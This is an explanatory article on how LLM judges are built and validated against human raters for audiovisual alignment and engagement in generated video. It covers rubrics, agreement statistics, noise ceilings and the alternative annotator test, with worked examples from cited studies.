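# Where LLM judges and human raters disagree on audiovisual alignment and engagement

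## What an LLM judge does and what it is asked to judge

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares pieces of content in place of a human rater. The model receives the content along with criteria written in ordinary language, and returns a judgment. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) lists scores, rankings, labels and pairwise preferences as forms this judgment can take. Early judges took only text, but newer ones also take images, video and sound, and researchers now use them to judge narrated lessons and film clips with generated soundtracks.

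People and LLM judges often give similar scores on criteria that can be checked against the content, such as whether a video covers a list of topics. They agree less on how well the sound fits the picture and how engaging the video is. These two disagreements may have different causes. People agree fairly well with each other about sound and picture, so a judge that disagrees with them is probably missing something in the clip. Engagement depends on who is watching, and human raters disagree with each other about it. A model with sharper perception would therefore judge sound and picture better, but might not judge engagement much better.

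### One judgment from start to finish

*Omni-Judge* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an omni-modal model, which takes text, images, video and audio together, and gives it a separate instruction for each of the nine qualities to be scored. The instruction for overall coherence describes the task, defines the quality, names the inputs and sets out a rubric, meaning the written criteria and scale that a rater follows. A score of 1 means that sound, picture and text clearly conflict, 3 means that they are somewhat coherent but key elements are missing, and 5 means that they all agree.

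In the worked example, a user asked a video generator for a Scandinavian bedroom with plants and a girl working at a computer. The judge received that request, a sample of frames from the finished clip, and the soundtrack. Its written answer covered the picture first (light wood, plants, a desk, the girl) and then the sound of typing, which suited someone at a computer. The answer mentioned the lack of any other sound as a possible minor gap, dismissed it, and ended by calling the alignment very good, the rubric's label for a 5. Six doctoral students rated the clips on the same nine qualities and five-point scale, so their scores can be compared with the judge's.

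Some judges also get a reference, which is an answer known or presumed to be right. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows why this helps. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could work out on its own that the books in a maths problem cost $280, but when it judged two chatbots' answers to the same problem, it endorsed a wrong total of $295. In 20 trials on maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times without a reference, but only 3 times when the prompt included a solution it had produced separately beforehand. Videos rarely have such a reference because no single version is the correct one. The nearest equivalents are a script or a list of learning points, which specify what the video should contain but not how it should sound or feel.

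Judges also differ in what they output. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a judge for teaching videos in which one component processes the video and writes a timestamped outline with a list of possible factual and visual errors, while two others give scores from 1 to 5. The list is more useful than a score to anyone who has to fix the video. *VABench* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases some of its scores on answers to individual questions. Each clip comes with three to seven detailed questions about its sound and three to seven about its picture. The judge decides which of these the clip satisfies, and the score is the share satisfied, averaged over all clips.

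Not all judges write out their reasoning. The simplest one in *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judges, names its preferred response without explanation. The prompt in *Think, then Score* (2026) requires the model to reason in plain text before giving any score, and to translate abstract words in a request into things a camera could record, so that "loneliness" might become dark lighting. A person can check written reasoning, but it may not be what produced the score.

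### Absolute scores and pairwise comparisons

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) represents a judgment as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidates and R is the result. Judging one candidate is called absolute or pointwise scoring, and judging two is called pairwise comparison. For absolute scoring, Zheng and colleagues prompted the judge to give a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. For pairwise comparison, they prompted it to say which of two answers was better and allowed a tie.

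Pairwise comparison is hard to scale because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Six systems make 15 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, so in their main experiments they judged every pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. Absolute scoring avoids both problems, but it can miss small differences, and the scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

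Pairwise judging and absolute scoring can also order answers differently. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that a judge can give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when the two appear side by side. Which mode to use depends on what the result is for. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences and absolute scoring with work such as grading, where a mark has to mean something on its own. The judges of Liang, Hua and Dong and their colleagues all give absolute scores, which makes the rubric important. A judge and a person may rank two clips identically but give them different scores if one treats a 4 as ordinary and the other treats it as excellent.

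### What the judge receives

An LLM judge will usually produce a score even for qualities it cannot assess from its input. Text-only judges work from transcripts, scripts and descriptions. *CourseBlueprint* (Islam, Manik and Wang, 2026) scores the engagement of generated lecture videos with a judge that receives the narration and a written description of the visual hook on each slide, but not the video. The judge therefore cannot detect a dull voice or an ugly slide.

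Frame-based judges get still images from the video, often with a transcript of the speech. *WeVisCut* (Mu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a system that edits long narrated videos, gives its judge contact sheets, which are grids of small timestamped stills. Such a judge can compare an image with the sentence that accompanies it, but it can take thunder, music or tone of voice into account only if someone has described them in text. An omni-modal judge also gets the soundtrack, but it normally works from a sample of the frames, which limits its ability to judge timing.

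Readers cannot tell from a system's label which kind of judging produced a particular score. Dong and colleagues mark every criterion in their rubric with the input it needs: the transcript for topic coverage, the picture for visual design, and the transcript and audio together for pacing. But the EduPanel component that scores factual accuracy and coverage is text-only and relies on a report from the component that processed the video. If that report leaves out a mislabelled diagram, the score cannot reflect it.

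### Why judges came into use, and the 2023 result

Older automatic measures for text, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference. They can't work without a reference, and they give no credit for a good point that the reference lacks. Lim, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2025) describe this weakness in *LecEval*, their study of lecture slides. Generated video poses a similar problem. Many existing benchmarks for sound compare a clip's audio with a real recording, but as Hua and colleagues note, a clip generated from a sentence has no such recording.

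Human panels have neither defect, and they remain the standard researchers check everything else against, but they are slow and cost money. Lim and colleagues trained three annotators, who then rated 2,097 slides on four criteria, which comes to about 25,000 ratings for one dataset. An LLM judge can repeat work on that scale whenever a developer changes the system.

The best-known early evidence that an LLM judge could substitute for human raters came from Zheng and colleagues in 2023. They asked six chatbots 80 two-part questions and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On answers to the first part, GPT-4 and a human picked the same winner 85% of the time, while two humans did so 81% of the time. Votes sampled from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, showed similar agreement. These results are the source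 of the often-repeated claim that LLM judges match human preferences more than 80% of the time.

That figure is based on 859 of 1,343 votes because it excludes ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement also rose with the difference in performance between the chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

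The content was all text, in eight categories ranging from writing and roleplay to maths and coding. One question asked for "an engaging travel blog post" about Hawaii, but neither GPT-4 nor the voters scored engagement separately. They combined helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and other qualities into a single preference. The result is therefore good evidence about chat answers in 2023, but it has no bearing on whether a judge can tell when a sound comes late.

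### Structural criteria and subjective qualities

For example, a two-minute video might explain to schoolchildren why thunder follows lightning. The brief asks for subtitles and four points in order: charge builds up in a cloud, lightning discharges it, the heated air expands with a bang, and sound travels more slowly than light, so a three-second gap puts the strike about a kilometre away.

A structural criterion is one that a rater can settle by pointing to a feature of the content. Examples are whether the video has subtitles, whether it includes all four points, and whether they come in the right order. Suppose the video never mentions the heated air, and one rater gives it 5 for format, 5 for order and 3 for coverage. A second rater who gave a higher score for coverage can see the omission by checking the video again. Published rubrics have many criteria of this kind. *Helping Figures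 Tell their Story! Paper-Grounded Video Generation Explaining Complex Scientific Figures* (2026) includes order matching and concept coverage, and Mu and colleagues compare the planned shots with the finished ones in presence, duration and order.

A quality is subjective if its rating depends partly on the viewer's perception, taste or situation. For example, two raters watching the same video might both find the thunder convincing and give the sound a 4. The first finds the presenter tiresome and gives engagement a 2, while the second likes the presenter and gives it a 4. Watching the video again will not settle their disagreement about engagement, because neither rater has overlooked anything.

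A rubric can define a subjective quality such as engagement by features that raters can check. For a 5 on engagement, Islam and colleagues require that every slide open with a hook such as a question or paradox, that at least 80% of slides recall an earlier concept by name, and that analogies appear where the material is abstract. A narration that reads like a list of definitions gets a 1. Raters can count hooks, so they should find it easy to agree on scores. But the rubric measures only the presence of devices meant to engage people, and a class may not find them engaging.

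### Three kinds of audiovisual alignment

"Audiovisual alignment" covers three different things, and the thunder video could fail at any one of them while passing the others.

| Kind | What it asks | A failure in the thunder video |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic alignment | Are sound, picture and text about the same thing? | Birdsong plays over the storm |
| Synchronisation | Do sound and picture happen at the right moment relative to each other? | The thunder is real but comes before its flash |
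| Narration match | Does the picture support what the narrator is saying at that moment? | The narrator has reached the speed of sound while the screen still shows charge building up |

Liang and colleagues keep the first two apart with separate instructions. For synchronisation, the model is told to judge when a sound happens, regardless of what the sound is. Sometimes a sound should come later than the event that causes it. If a video lesson shows lightning striking a kilometre away and plays the thunder at the instant of the flash, it contradicts what it is teaching, and a judge has to understand the scene to notice. The semantic instruction also covers whether background music suits the mood of the picture, which people may disagree about even when they agree that thunder belongs in a storm. Where silence fits, the model is told to give it a neutral 3.

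Hua and colleagues, by contrast, have their omni-modal judge give a single alignment score from 1 to 5 for meaning and timing together. A 3 could therefore mean that the clip has the wrong sounds or that the right sounds come at the wrong moments. The researchers also measure timing separately with specialised models, one of which checks speech against lip movements.

Mu and colleagues define narration match as whether the visuals support the concurrent narration. Timing matters, but less strictly than for lip movements, since a picture that arrives a second after its sentence may still illustrate it. Lim and colleagues have a similar-sounding criterion, the alignment of verbal and visual content, but their raters compare a whole slide with the text of everything the lecturer said about it, so a lecturer who explained the bottom of the slide while pointing at the top would not be marked down.

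### Rated and behavioural engagement

Rated engagement is a score that a person or a model gives for how engaging content is. In the study by Lim and colleagues, annotators viewed a slide, read the accompanying text and rated from 1 to 5 how well it connected with and motivated an audience. Behavioural engagement is what viewers do, such as how long they watch, where they stop and whether they come back. Islam and colleagues cite research on behavioural engagement that found that the production style and pacing of online lectures affect whether learners persist with them.

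Rated engagement can easily differ from viewing behavior. A pupil may call the thunder video delightful but switch it off after forty seconds because she already knows the answer. Another may find a video dreary but watch it to the end because she has a test the next morning. An LLM judge's score is a form of rated engagement. Comparing its scores with human ratings can show whether it predicts people's opinions, but only viewing records could show whether it predicts what they watch.

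The person rating a video is often not its intended viewer. Lim's annotators were experts scoring on behalf of an imagined audience. Dong and colleagues specify the audience for the qualities they score by giving the judge a profile of the intended student, with a grade level, an attention budget and a list of what the student does and does not know. In their example, a mathematically detailed explanation of neural networks may suit an advanced student and overwhelm a beginner, so a single score for that video would be wrong for one of them.

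## How agreement between a judge and people is measured

Researchers check an LLM judge by comparing its scores with people's scores for the same content. The result depends heavily on the method of comparison. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of five AI-written summaries of legal cases, scored from 1 to 9 with a pass mark of 7. A worker who knows paralegal work gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, while a judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the worker, but the worker would accept three of them and the judge would accept none.

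### Order, distance and chance

A common statistic is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the judge's and the person's scores for item i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means the paired scores lie on a rising straight line. Because the formula subtracts each rater's average, adding a point to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The harsh judge of the case summaries therefore has a correlation of 1.

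Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so it depends only on order. Kendall's τ also depends only on order. It takes all the pairs that n items can form, and counts the pairs that both raters put in the same order (C) and those they put in opposite orders (D):

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Short scales produce many ties, and a common version of Kendall's τ, called τ-b, corrects for them. Ties can make a large difference to measured agreement. Lyu and Thompson found that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave such uniform scores that it scored only 5.1% of the pairs differently among those that workers had scored differently. It ordered 63% of that 5.1% correctly, but its accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing, when each tie counted as half correct.

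Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two scores, Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ| / n. It shows the harsh judge's error of 4 points, but it can be low even for a poor judge when all the scores cluster. Suppose people give eight of ten clips a 4, one clip a 3 and one clip a 5. A judge that gives every clip a 4 has an error of only 0.2 and matches people on 80% of the clips, though it gives the best and worst clips the same score. A judge that swaps the scores of the best and worst clips has an error of only 0.4.

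Chance-corrected statistics compare the observed disagreement with the disagreement that would arise by chance. For two raters, the usual one is weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of items that the judge scored i and the person scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if each kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. The weight wᵢⱼ is often (i − j)², so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. For both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that gives every clip a 4 gets a kappa of 0 even though it matches people 80% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree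 Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports that raw agreement greatly overstated how consistent judges were where one label dominated.

| Statistic | Harsh judge with the right order | Judge that swaps the best and worst clips |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall (τ-b) | 1 | −1 |
| Mean absolute error | 4 points | 0.4 points |
| Weighted kappa, squared weights | 0.2 | −1 |
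| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | −0.2 | −0.9 |

Kappa is higher than alpha for the harsh judge because it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own mix of scores, which makes some allowance for a judge that uses only the bottom of the scale. Alpha pools everyone's scores first and makes no such allowance. A low alpha alone does not show whether raters disagree about the order of the items or the level of the scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, therefore reports alpha with Spearman's ρ, since a low alpha with a high ρ would mean that raters rank items similarly but use the scale differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports weighted kappa along with each judge's offset, which is its average score minus the average human label.

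A judge with a small offset can still be badly wrong about how many responses are acceptable. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 workers' ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. The workers found 61% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3% to 98%, even though 25 of the 33 had a pair accuracy of at least 60%. One configuration, based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, averaged just 0.12 points above the workers but overstated the acceptable share by 17 percentage points. The cause was score compression, which means that a judge uses a narrower part of the scale than human raters do. Its scores bunched near the pass mark, where a small shift moves many responses from one side to the other. Assessing whether a judge's scores can be used as marks therefore requires their spread as well as the correlation and the offset.

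### The human ceiling

People disagree with each other, so even an excellent judge will not correlate perfectly with their ratings. Researchers use the agreement between human raters, called the human ceiling, as the standard for a judge. From it they can calculate the noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation an error-free judge could reach with the human ratings.

The calculation relies on reliability, the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences between items and not noise. For single human ratings, it equals the correlation to expect between two raters who score the same items. Noise on either side lowers the observed correlation, an effect called attenuation:

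observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge's reliability × human reliability)

If the judge's scores contain no noise, the noise ceiling is the square root of the human reliability. Averaging several people's ratings raises that reliability. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate the reliability of the mean of n people's ratings as nR / (1 + (n − 1)R), where R is the reliability of a single rating.

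Lim and colleagues' slide ratings give two values of R, 0.84 and 0.57. With three raters, the reliability of the mean is 3 × 0.84 / (1 + 2 × 0.84) = 0.940 for the first and 3 × 0.57 / (1 + 2 × 0.57) = 0.799 for the second. The noise ceilings are the square roots of these reliabilities, about 0.97 and 0.89.

Suppose a judge correlates with people at 0.80 on the more reliable quality and at 0.30 on the less reliable one. If the judge were equally good at both, its correlation on the second would be 0.80 × 0.894 / 0.970, or about 0.74. Human disagreement therefore explains the fall from 0.80 to 0.74, but not the further fall to 0.30.

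Noise in the judge's own scores could also contribute. A judge may score the same item differently on different runs, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) measures this inconsistency with Krippendorff's alpha. But even if the judge were perfectly reliable on the first quality, its reliability on the second would have to be only about 0.17 for noise alone to lower the correlation from 0.74 to 0.3. If its reliability on the second is higher, the judge must be scoring something different from what people are scoring.

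When single ratings are very noisy, the number of raters matters much more. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's estimates of how safe streets look in images with people's ratings. The reliability of a single rating was 0.138, so the noise ceiling would be about 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The model's observed correlation was 0.262 and the study's ceiling was 0.737, so the corrected correlation was 0.262 / 0.737 = 0.355. The model's agreement with people was therefore stronger than the raw correlation indicated, but still weak.

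Attenuation formulas treat every difference between raters as noise. This is reasonable when one rater missed that a sound came late, but less so for engagement, where raters may differ in taste. Adding raters then gives a more precise estimate of the average taste, but a judge that matches this average may still be wrong about each of two viewers who disagree.

### The matched reference

The noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation a perfect judge could reach, can be far above what one person achieves. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) scores the fluency of people speaking a second language and compares those scores with the average of 80 raters. That average is so reliable that the noise ceiling is 0.99, yet a single trained rater correlates with it at only about 0.6. A model with a correlation of 0.7 would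 be well short of perfect but better than a typical rater.

Comparing an LLM judge with a single human rater is fair only if both are measured against the same reference scores. Averaging several people's scores reduces noise, so a rater's scores usually correlate better with the mean than with any one person's scores. Some researchers compare the judge with the mean but compare people with each other, which favors the judge.

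Suppose three raters' scores have the same spread and correlate with each other at 0.36, while a judge's scores correlate with each rater's at 0.30. The judge's correlation with the raters' mean is 3 × 0.30 / √(3 + 6 × 0.36), or about 0.40. This is higher than the human figure of 0.36, so the judge looks better than a person even though it agrees with each rater less than the raters agree with each other. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in real ratings. Comparing the judges with the raters' mean instead of with individual raters raised their correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, above the human figure of 0.474.

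A matched reference solves this by holding out one rater and comparing both that rater and the judge with the mean of the other two. In the example, the held-out rater then gets 0.44 and the judge gets 0.36, which restores the correct order. The mean must exclude the held-out rater's own scores, because including them would raise that rater's result to 0.76, largely for agreeing with themselves.

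### Single items and whole systems

Item-level agreement is how closely the judge's scores for individual pieces of content, such as clips, match people's scores. System-level agreement is how closely the judge and people agree on the ranking of the systems that made the content. Researchers calculate it by comparing the systems' average scores, and it is often much higher than item-level agreement.

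For example, suppose that 30% of the variation in both the judge's and people's scores comes from which system made the clip, that the judge and people agree completely about the systems, and that the remaining variation is unrelated. The item-level correlation is 0.30. Averaging over 100 clips per system cuts the unrelated variation from 0.70 to 0.007, so the correlation between system averages rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.007), or about 0.98. This judge would be excellent for choosing a video generator, even though its scores would be no help in choosing the best of ten clips from the same generator.

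High system-level agreement can also rest on very few data points. Four systems can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a judge that ranked them at random would match the human ranking exactly one time in 24.

A judge can also agree better with people on individual items but worse on averages. Lyu and Thompson compared a fine-tuned judge that scored one response at a time with a version that saw examples and scored about five responses together. The second version put responses in a better order, but its averages for tasks and occupations agreed less well with the workers' averages. A judge can rank the responses correctly within each of two tasks and still be too generous on one task and too harsh on the other. Across nearly all their configurations, Lyu and Thompson found more than 7,000 pairs of tasks where a judge ordered the responses correctly within both tasks but its averages moved in the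 opposite direction from the workers'.

### The alternative annotator test

Correlations have no natural threshold for deciding whether a judge agrees with people well enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether an LLM can replace a human rater. The test needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

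The procedure starts by holding out one rater and measuring, for each item, how far the judge and that rater each are from the remaining raters. For numerical scores, the distance is the root mean squared error. Suppose the remaining raters give a clip 4 and 5, the held-out rater gives it 2, and the judge gives it 4. The judge's distance is √[(0² + 1²)/2] = 0.71, and the held-out rater's is √[(2² + 3²)/2] = 2.55. The judge is closer, so it wins this clip. A tie counts as a win for both.

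The share of all items that the judge wins or ties is ρ_f, and the held-out rater's share is ρ_h. A statistical test checks whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the LLM. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The procedure repeats the test for every rater, with a correction for multiple tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them. The average of ρ_f over all raters, called the average advantage probability, is used to compare judges.

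This design includes a matched reference because it compares the judge and the held-out rater with the same people. Calderon and colleagues applied it to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With plain prompts, most models passed on some datasets, but none passed on chatbot comparisons from MT-Bench, the question set Zheng and colleagues used for their favourable 2023 result. The stricter test, which also used different models and ratings, led to a less favourable conclusion. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on colour features, such as the number of colours, but the models struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry.

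A judge can do well on this test even if it can't tell good items from bad ones. Calderon and colleagues prove that for numerical scores the best possible judge always gives the raters' mean, so a judge that stays near the middle has an advantage when human scores cluster. On SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, the small model Mistral-v3 had a Pearson correlation of 0.12 with people but the highest average advantage probability of the six judges, 0.62. GPT-4o had a higher correlation, 0.54, but a lower advantage probability, 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an imbalance in the human scores and suggest a correction for it.

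High disagreement among people makes the test harder to pass, because it becomes uncertain whether the judge or the person it is compared with is closer to the remaining raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor for datasets in which different people rated different items. The new test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the LLM's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the replacement would increase disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. This permitted increase grows with human disagreement, which makes the test easier to pass, and even random scores can pass when people barely agree. In simulations, random scores began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2.

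Under the standard prompt, 18 models tested on 20 datasets passed in 71 of 201 combinations. But the one video dataset, which records people's preferences between generated videos, had a human alpha of 0.04, and the two audio datasets had 0.01 and 0.05, so a pass on any of the three would mean little. This limit applies to these ratings, which cover overall preference and speech quality. Raters who scored only whether a sound arrives on time might agree much better.

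### When several ratings are defensible

All the measures so far assume that a single score fully captures a rater's opinion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater may consider several scores reasonable but have to choose one. A person scoring the background music in the thunder video might find both a 3 and a 4 fair. Guerdan and colleagues call such a task indeterminate and distinguish forced choice, in which the rater gives one score, from a response set, in which the rater marks every score that seems reasonable.

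Forcing raters to choose a single score can make a judge and people appear to disagree even when each would accept the other's score. If everyone would accept either a 3 or a 4 for each of 100 clips, but people choose 3 for 80 clips and 4 for 20, a judge that always chooses 4 agrees with them on only 20 clips. A judge that always chooses 3 agrees with them on 80, without understanding the clips any better.

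Guerdan and colleagues separate three sources of variation in human ratings with the formula O = F(Eθ). O is the distribution of scores that researchers see for an item. θ is the distribution of response sets (all the scores a rater finds reasonable for the item) that raters would give if they worked carefully. E adds their mistakes, and F describes how they pick one score from a set. Only θ reflects real differences in how people interpret the item. When five commercial models rated the toxicity of online comments, the usual validation methods selected a worse judge than a method that accounted for response sets.

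Response sets would be especially useful for comparing audiovisual alignment with engagement. Two raters who give a clip's sound a 3 and a 4 may each accept the other's score, while two who give the presenter a 2 and a 4 may each reject the other's. With single scores, both cases count as disagreement, but a judge could satisfy both raters only in the first.

### Separating the raters from the items

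A low average score may mean that a clip is poor or that its raters were strict. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the two separately. In the simplest one, the Rasch model, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The many-facet Rasch model extends this idea to ratings:

log[P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c

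The left side is the log odds that a rater gives a score of c + 1 rather than c. On the right, θᵢ is the quality of item i, ρᵣ is the severity of rater r, δ_d is how hard it is to score well on criterion d, and τ_c is the threshold between the two scores. Each extra unit of rater severity divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.7. The model estimates all the terms from the same ratings, so it can adjust a clip's estimated quality upward if its 3 came from a strict rater, provided that the raters have enough items in common.

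Cong and colleagues fitted this model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries from SummEval for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. They fitted it separately to ratings from eight humans, three of them experts, and from 17 open-weight judges with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the panels included only the experts and the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters.

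The main question was whether people and LLM judges find the same cases difficult. Residual hardness was defined as the average distance between a summary's ratings on one criterion and the ratings the fitted model predicts. Human and LLM residual hardness correlated at 0.15, and the relationship stayed weak among the experts and larger judges. With each panel's median hardness as the cutoff, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for the LLM panel, against 51% for the human panel. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Consistency involves checking claims against the article, so a checkable answer doesn't guarantee that judges will be steady on a criterion. However, these were small models, and larger ones may do better.

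Residual hardness measures how far ratings scatter around a model's predictions, which is different from item difficulty. The scatter may come from disagreement between raters or from the model fitting poorly. Residual hardness can also miss an error that all the judges share. If all 17 judges overrated a summary on every criterion, the model would give that summary a high quality estimate.

Do, Barajas and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control*, used a related model on video. Audio description is narration that tells blind and low-vision viewers what is on screen. Three accessibility experts scored 30 descriptions, three for each of ten videos, from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Four concern content: accuracy, priorities, consistency and faithfulness to the programme's meaning. The other two are timing and the choice between narrating in a natural pause and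 stopping the video. The reference score was the one at least two experts gave, or the median if all three differed. Another 25 people, 21 of them novices, and 19 models then rated the same descriptions.

Each rating earned 2 points if it matched the reference, 1 if it was off by one and 0 otherwise. A statistical model used these points to estimate how difficult each description was to rate and how proficient each rater was, meaning how close they came to the experts. People were slightly more proficient than AI models on most qualities, but the two groups overlapped substantially. The gap was widest on the choice of narration method, where many AI models scored low. Two of them suggested fitting narration into pauses in clips that had no pauses. General video skill was a poor guide to proficiency. Among seven AI models with scores on a video question-answering benchmark, the two top scorers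 were near the bottom as raters, though seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

Proficiency in this sense does not measure severity. A judge that is always one point too generous earns the same points as one that is randomly one point too high or too low, although a simple correction would fix only the first. A judge that always gives a 3 would earn at least partial credit whenever the reference lies between 2 and 4. The models also received each description as text with its start and end times, while people listened to it with the video. A model could therefore get the timing score right by comparing written timestamps, without hearing whether the narration overlapped with dialogue.

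## Which criteria judges and people agree on

Results from text and student work mostly fit the usual claim that LLM judges agree with people about structural criteria but not about subjective qualities. In two studies of generated video, however, the judges came close to people on persuasiveness and storytelling but fell well short on visual faults and movement. Studies can test the claim if they score several criteria or tasks and show how well people agree with each other.

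### Yes-or-no criteria

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), a test of voice assistants, reports some of the highest agreement between LLM judges and people. It has 452 recorded conversations and 1,712 yes-or-no criteria for the assistants' final replies, such as whether the reply avoids mentioning leather products. Human annotators and six LLM judges graded replies against these criteria. Kappa between judge and annotators ranged from 0.765 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.873 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The paper doesn't report how well annotators agreed with each other, but the best judge's kappa could be at most 0.13 below theirs.

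These criteria are easy to judge because each covers one thing, so nobody has to weigh strengths against weaknesses. The judge also reads the reply as text and doesn't need to hear anything. In one kind of task, the microphone picks up heavy rain behind the user's voice, and the user later asks what to wear. The assistant has to notice the rain, but the judge only has to check the reply against a written criterion, such as whether it recommends a raincoat. The person who wrote the criterion has already listened to the recording. The high kappa is therefore good evidence that judges can check text against a specific statement, but it doesn't show whether they can hear what is in a recording.

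### Tasks with and without a target

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge three tasks that leave different amounts of room for taste. Participants worked with a chatbot to recreate a target image, write a message applying for a sales job, and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5 on four criteria per task, such as whether the image had the right objects in the right places, or how funny and how novel the acronyms were. Three people scored 54 submissions per task with the same rubrics.

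| Task | Judge with the mean of three raters | One rater with another | Judge with one rater (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating an image | 0.575 | 0.387 | 0.44 |
| Job message | 0.171 | 0.280 | 0.12 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.156 | 0.226 | 0.11 |

The first two columns of figures are Spearman correlations from the study, and they average 0.301 and 0.298. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. They attribute the low correlations on the last two tasks to subjectivity rather than to an unreliable judge.

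However, the first two columns use different references, which favours the judge. The last column shows the judge's approximate correlation with a single rater, calculated by multiplying its original correlation by √(3 + 6r)/3, where r is the correlation between raters. This assumes that the raters' scores have the same spread. The judge is still slightly ahead of a human rater on images, but its correlation is less than half the human figure on the other two tasks.

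Human disagreement explains only a small part of this drop. The noise ceiling for the mean of three raters is about 0.81 for images, 0.73 for job messages and 0.68 for acronyms. If the judge were equally good at all three tasks, it would have scored about 0.52 on the messages and 0.49 on the acronyms, but it actually scored 0.17 and 0.16. These estimates are rough, though. With 54 submissions, the 95% confidence interval for the job messages runs from about −0.1 to 0.4, so the judge could still be as good as a typical rater.

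Some of the disagreement over the job messages may also reflect a difference in information rather than taste. The judge's prompt included the job advert and the instructions to participants, one of which was to address the message to Dr. Rogers. The raters saw only the message. If a message began "Dear Hiring Manager", the judge could mark it down for breaking a rule that the raters might not have had in mind.

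### Interpretation and student presentations

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM judge on interpretations of interviews. Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with maths teachers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all of the interpretations, and trained raters scored a sample of 60 for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters per interpretation. The reliability of a single human rating ranged from 0.49 to 0.55 across the three criteria.

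The judge's ranking of the five models had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. With only five models, this is weak evidence of agreement, since a random ranking would match the human one at least this well about 18% of the time. The judge and the raters ranked the same two models lowest, but the raters ranked GPT-5.1 first and the judge ranked it third. One of the lowest two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, a structural fault that anyone could notice, but the raters still ranked it third for accuracy.

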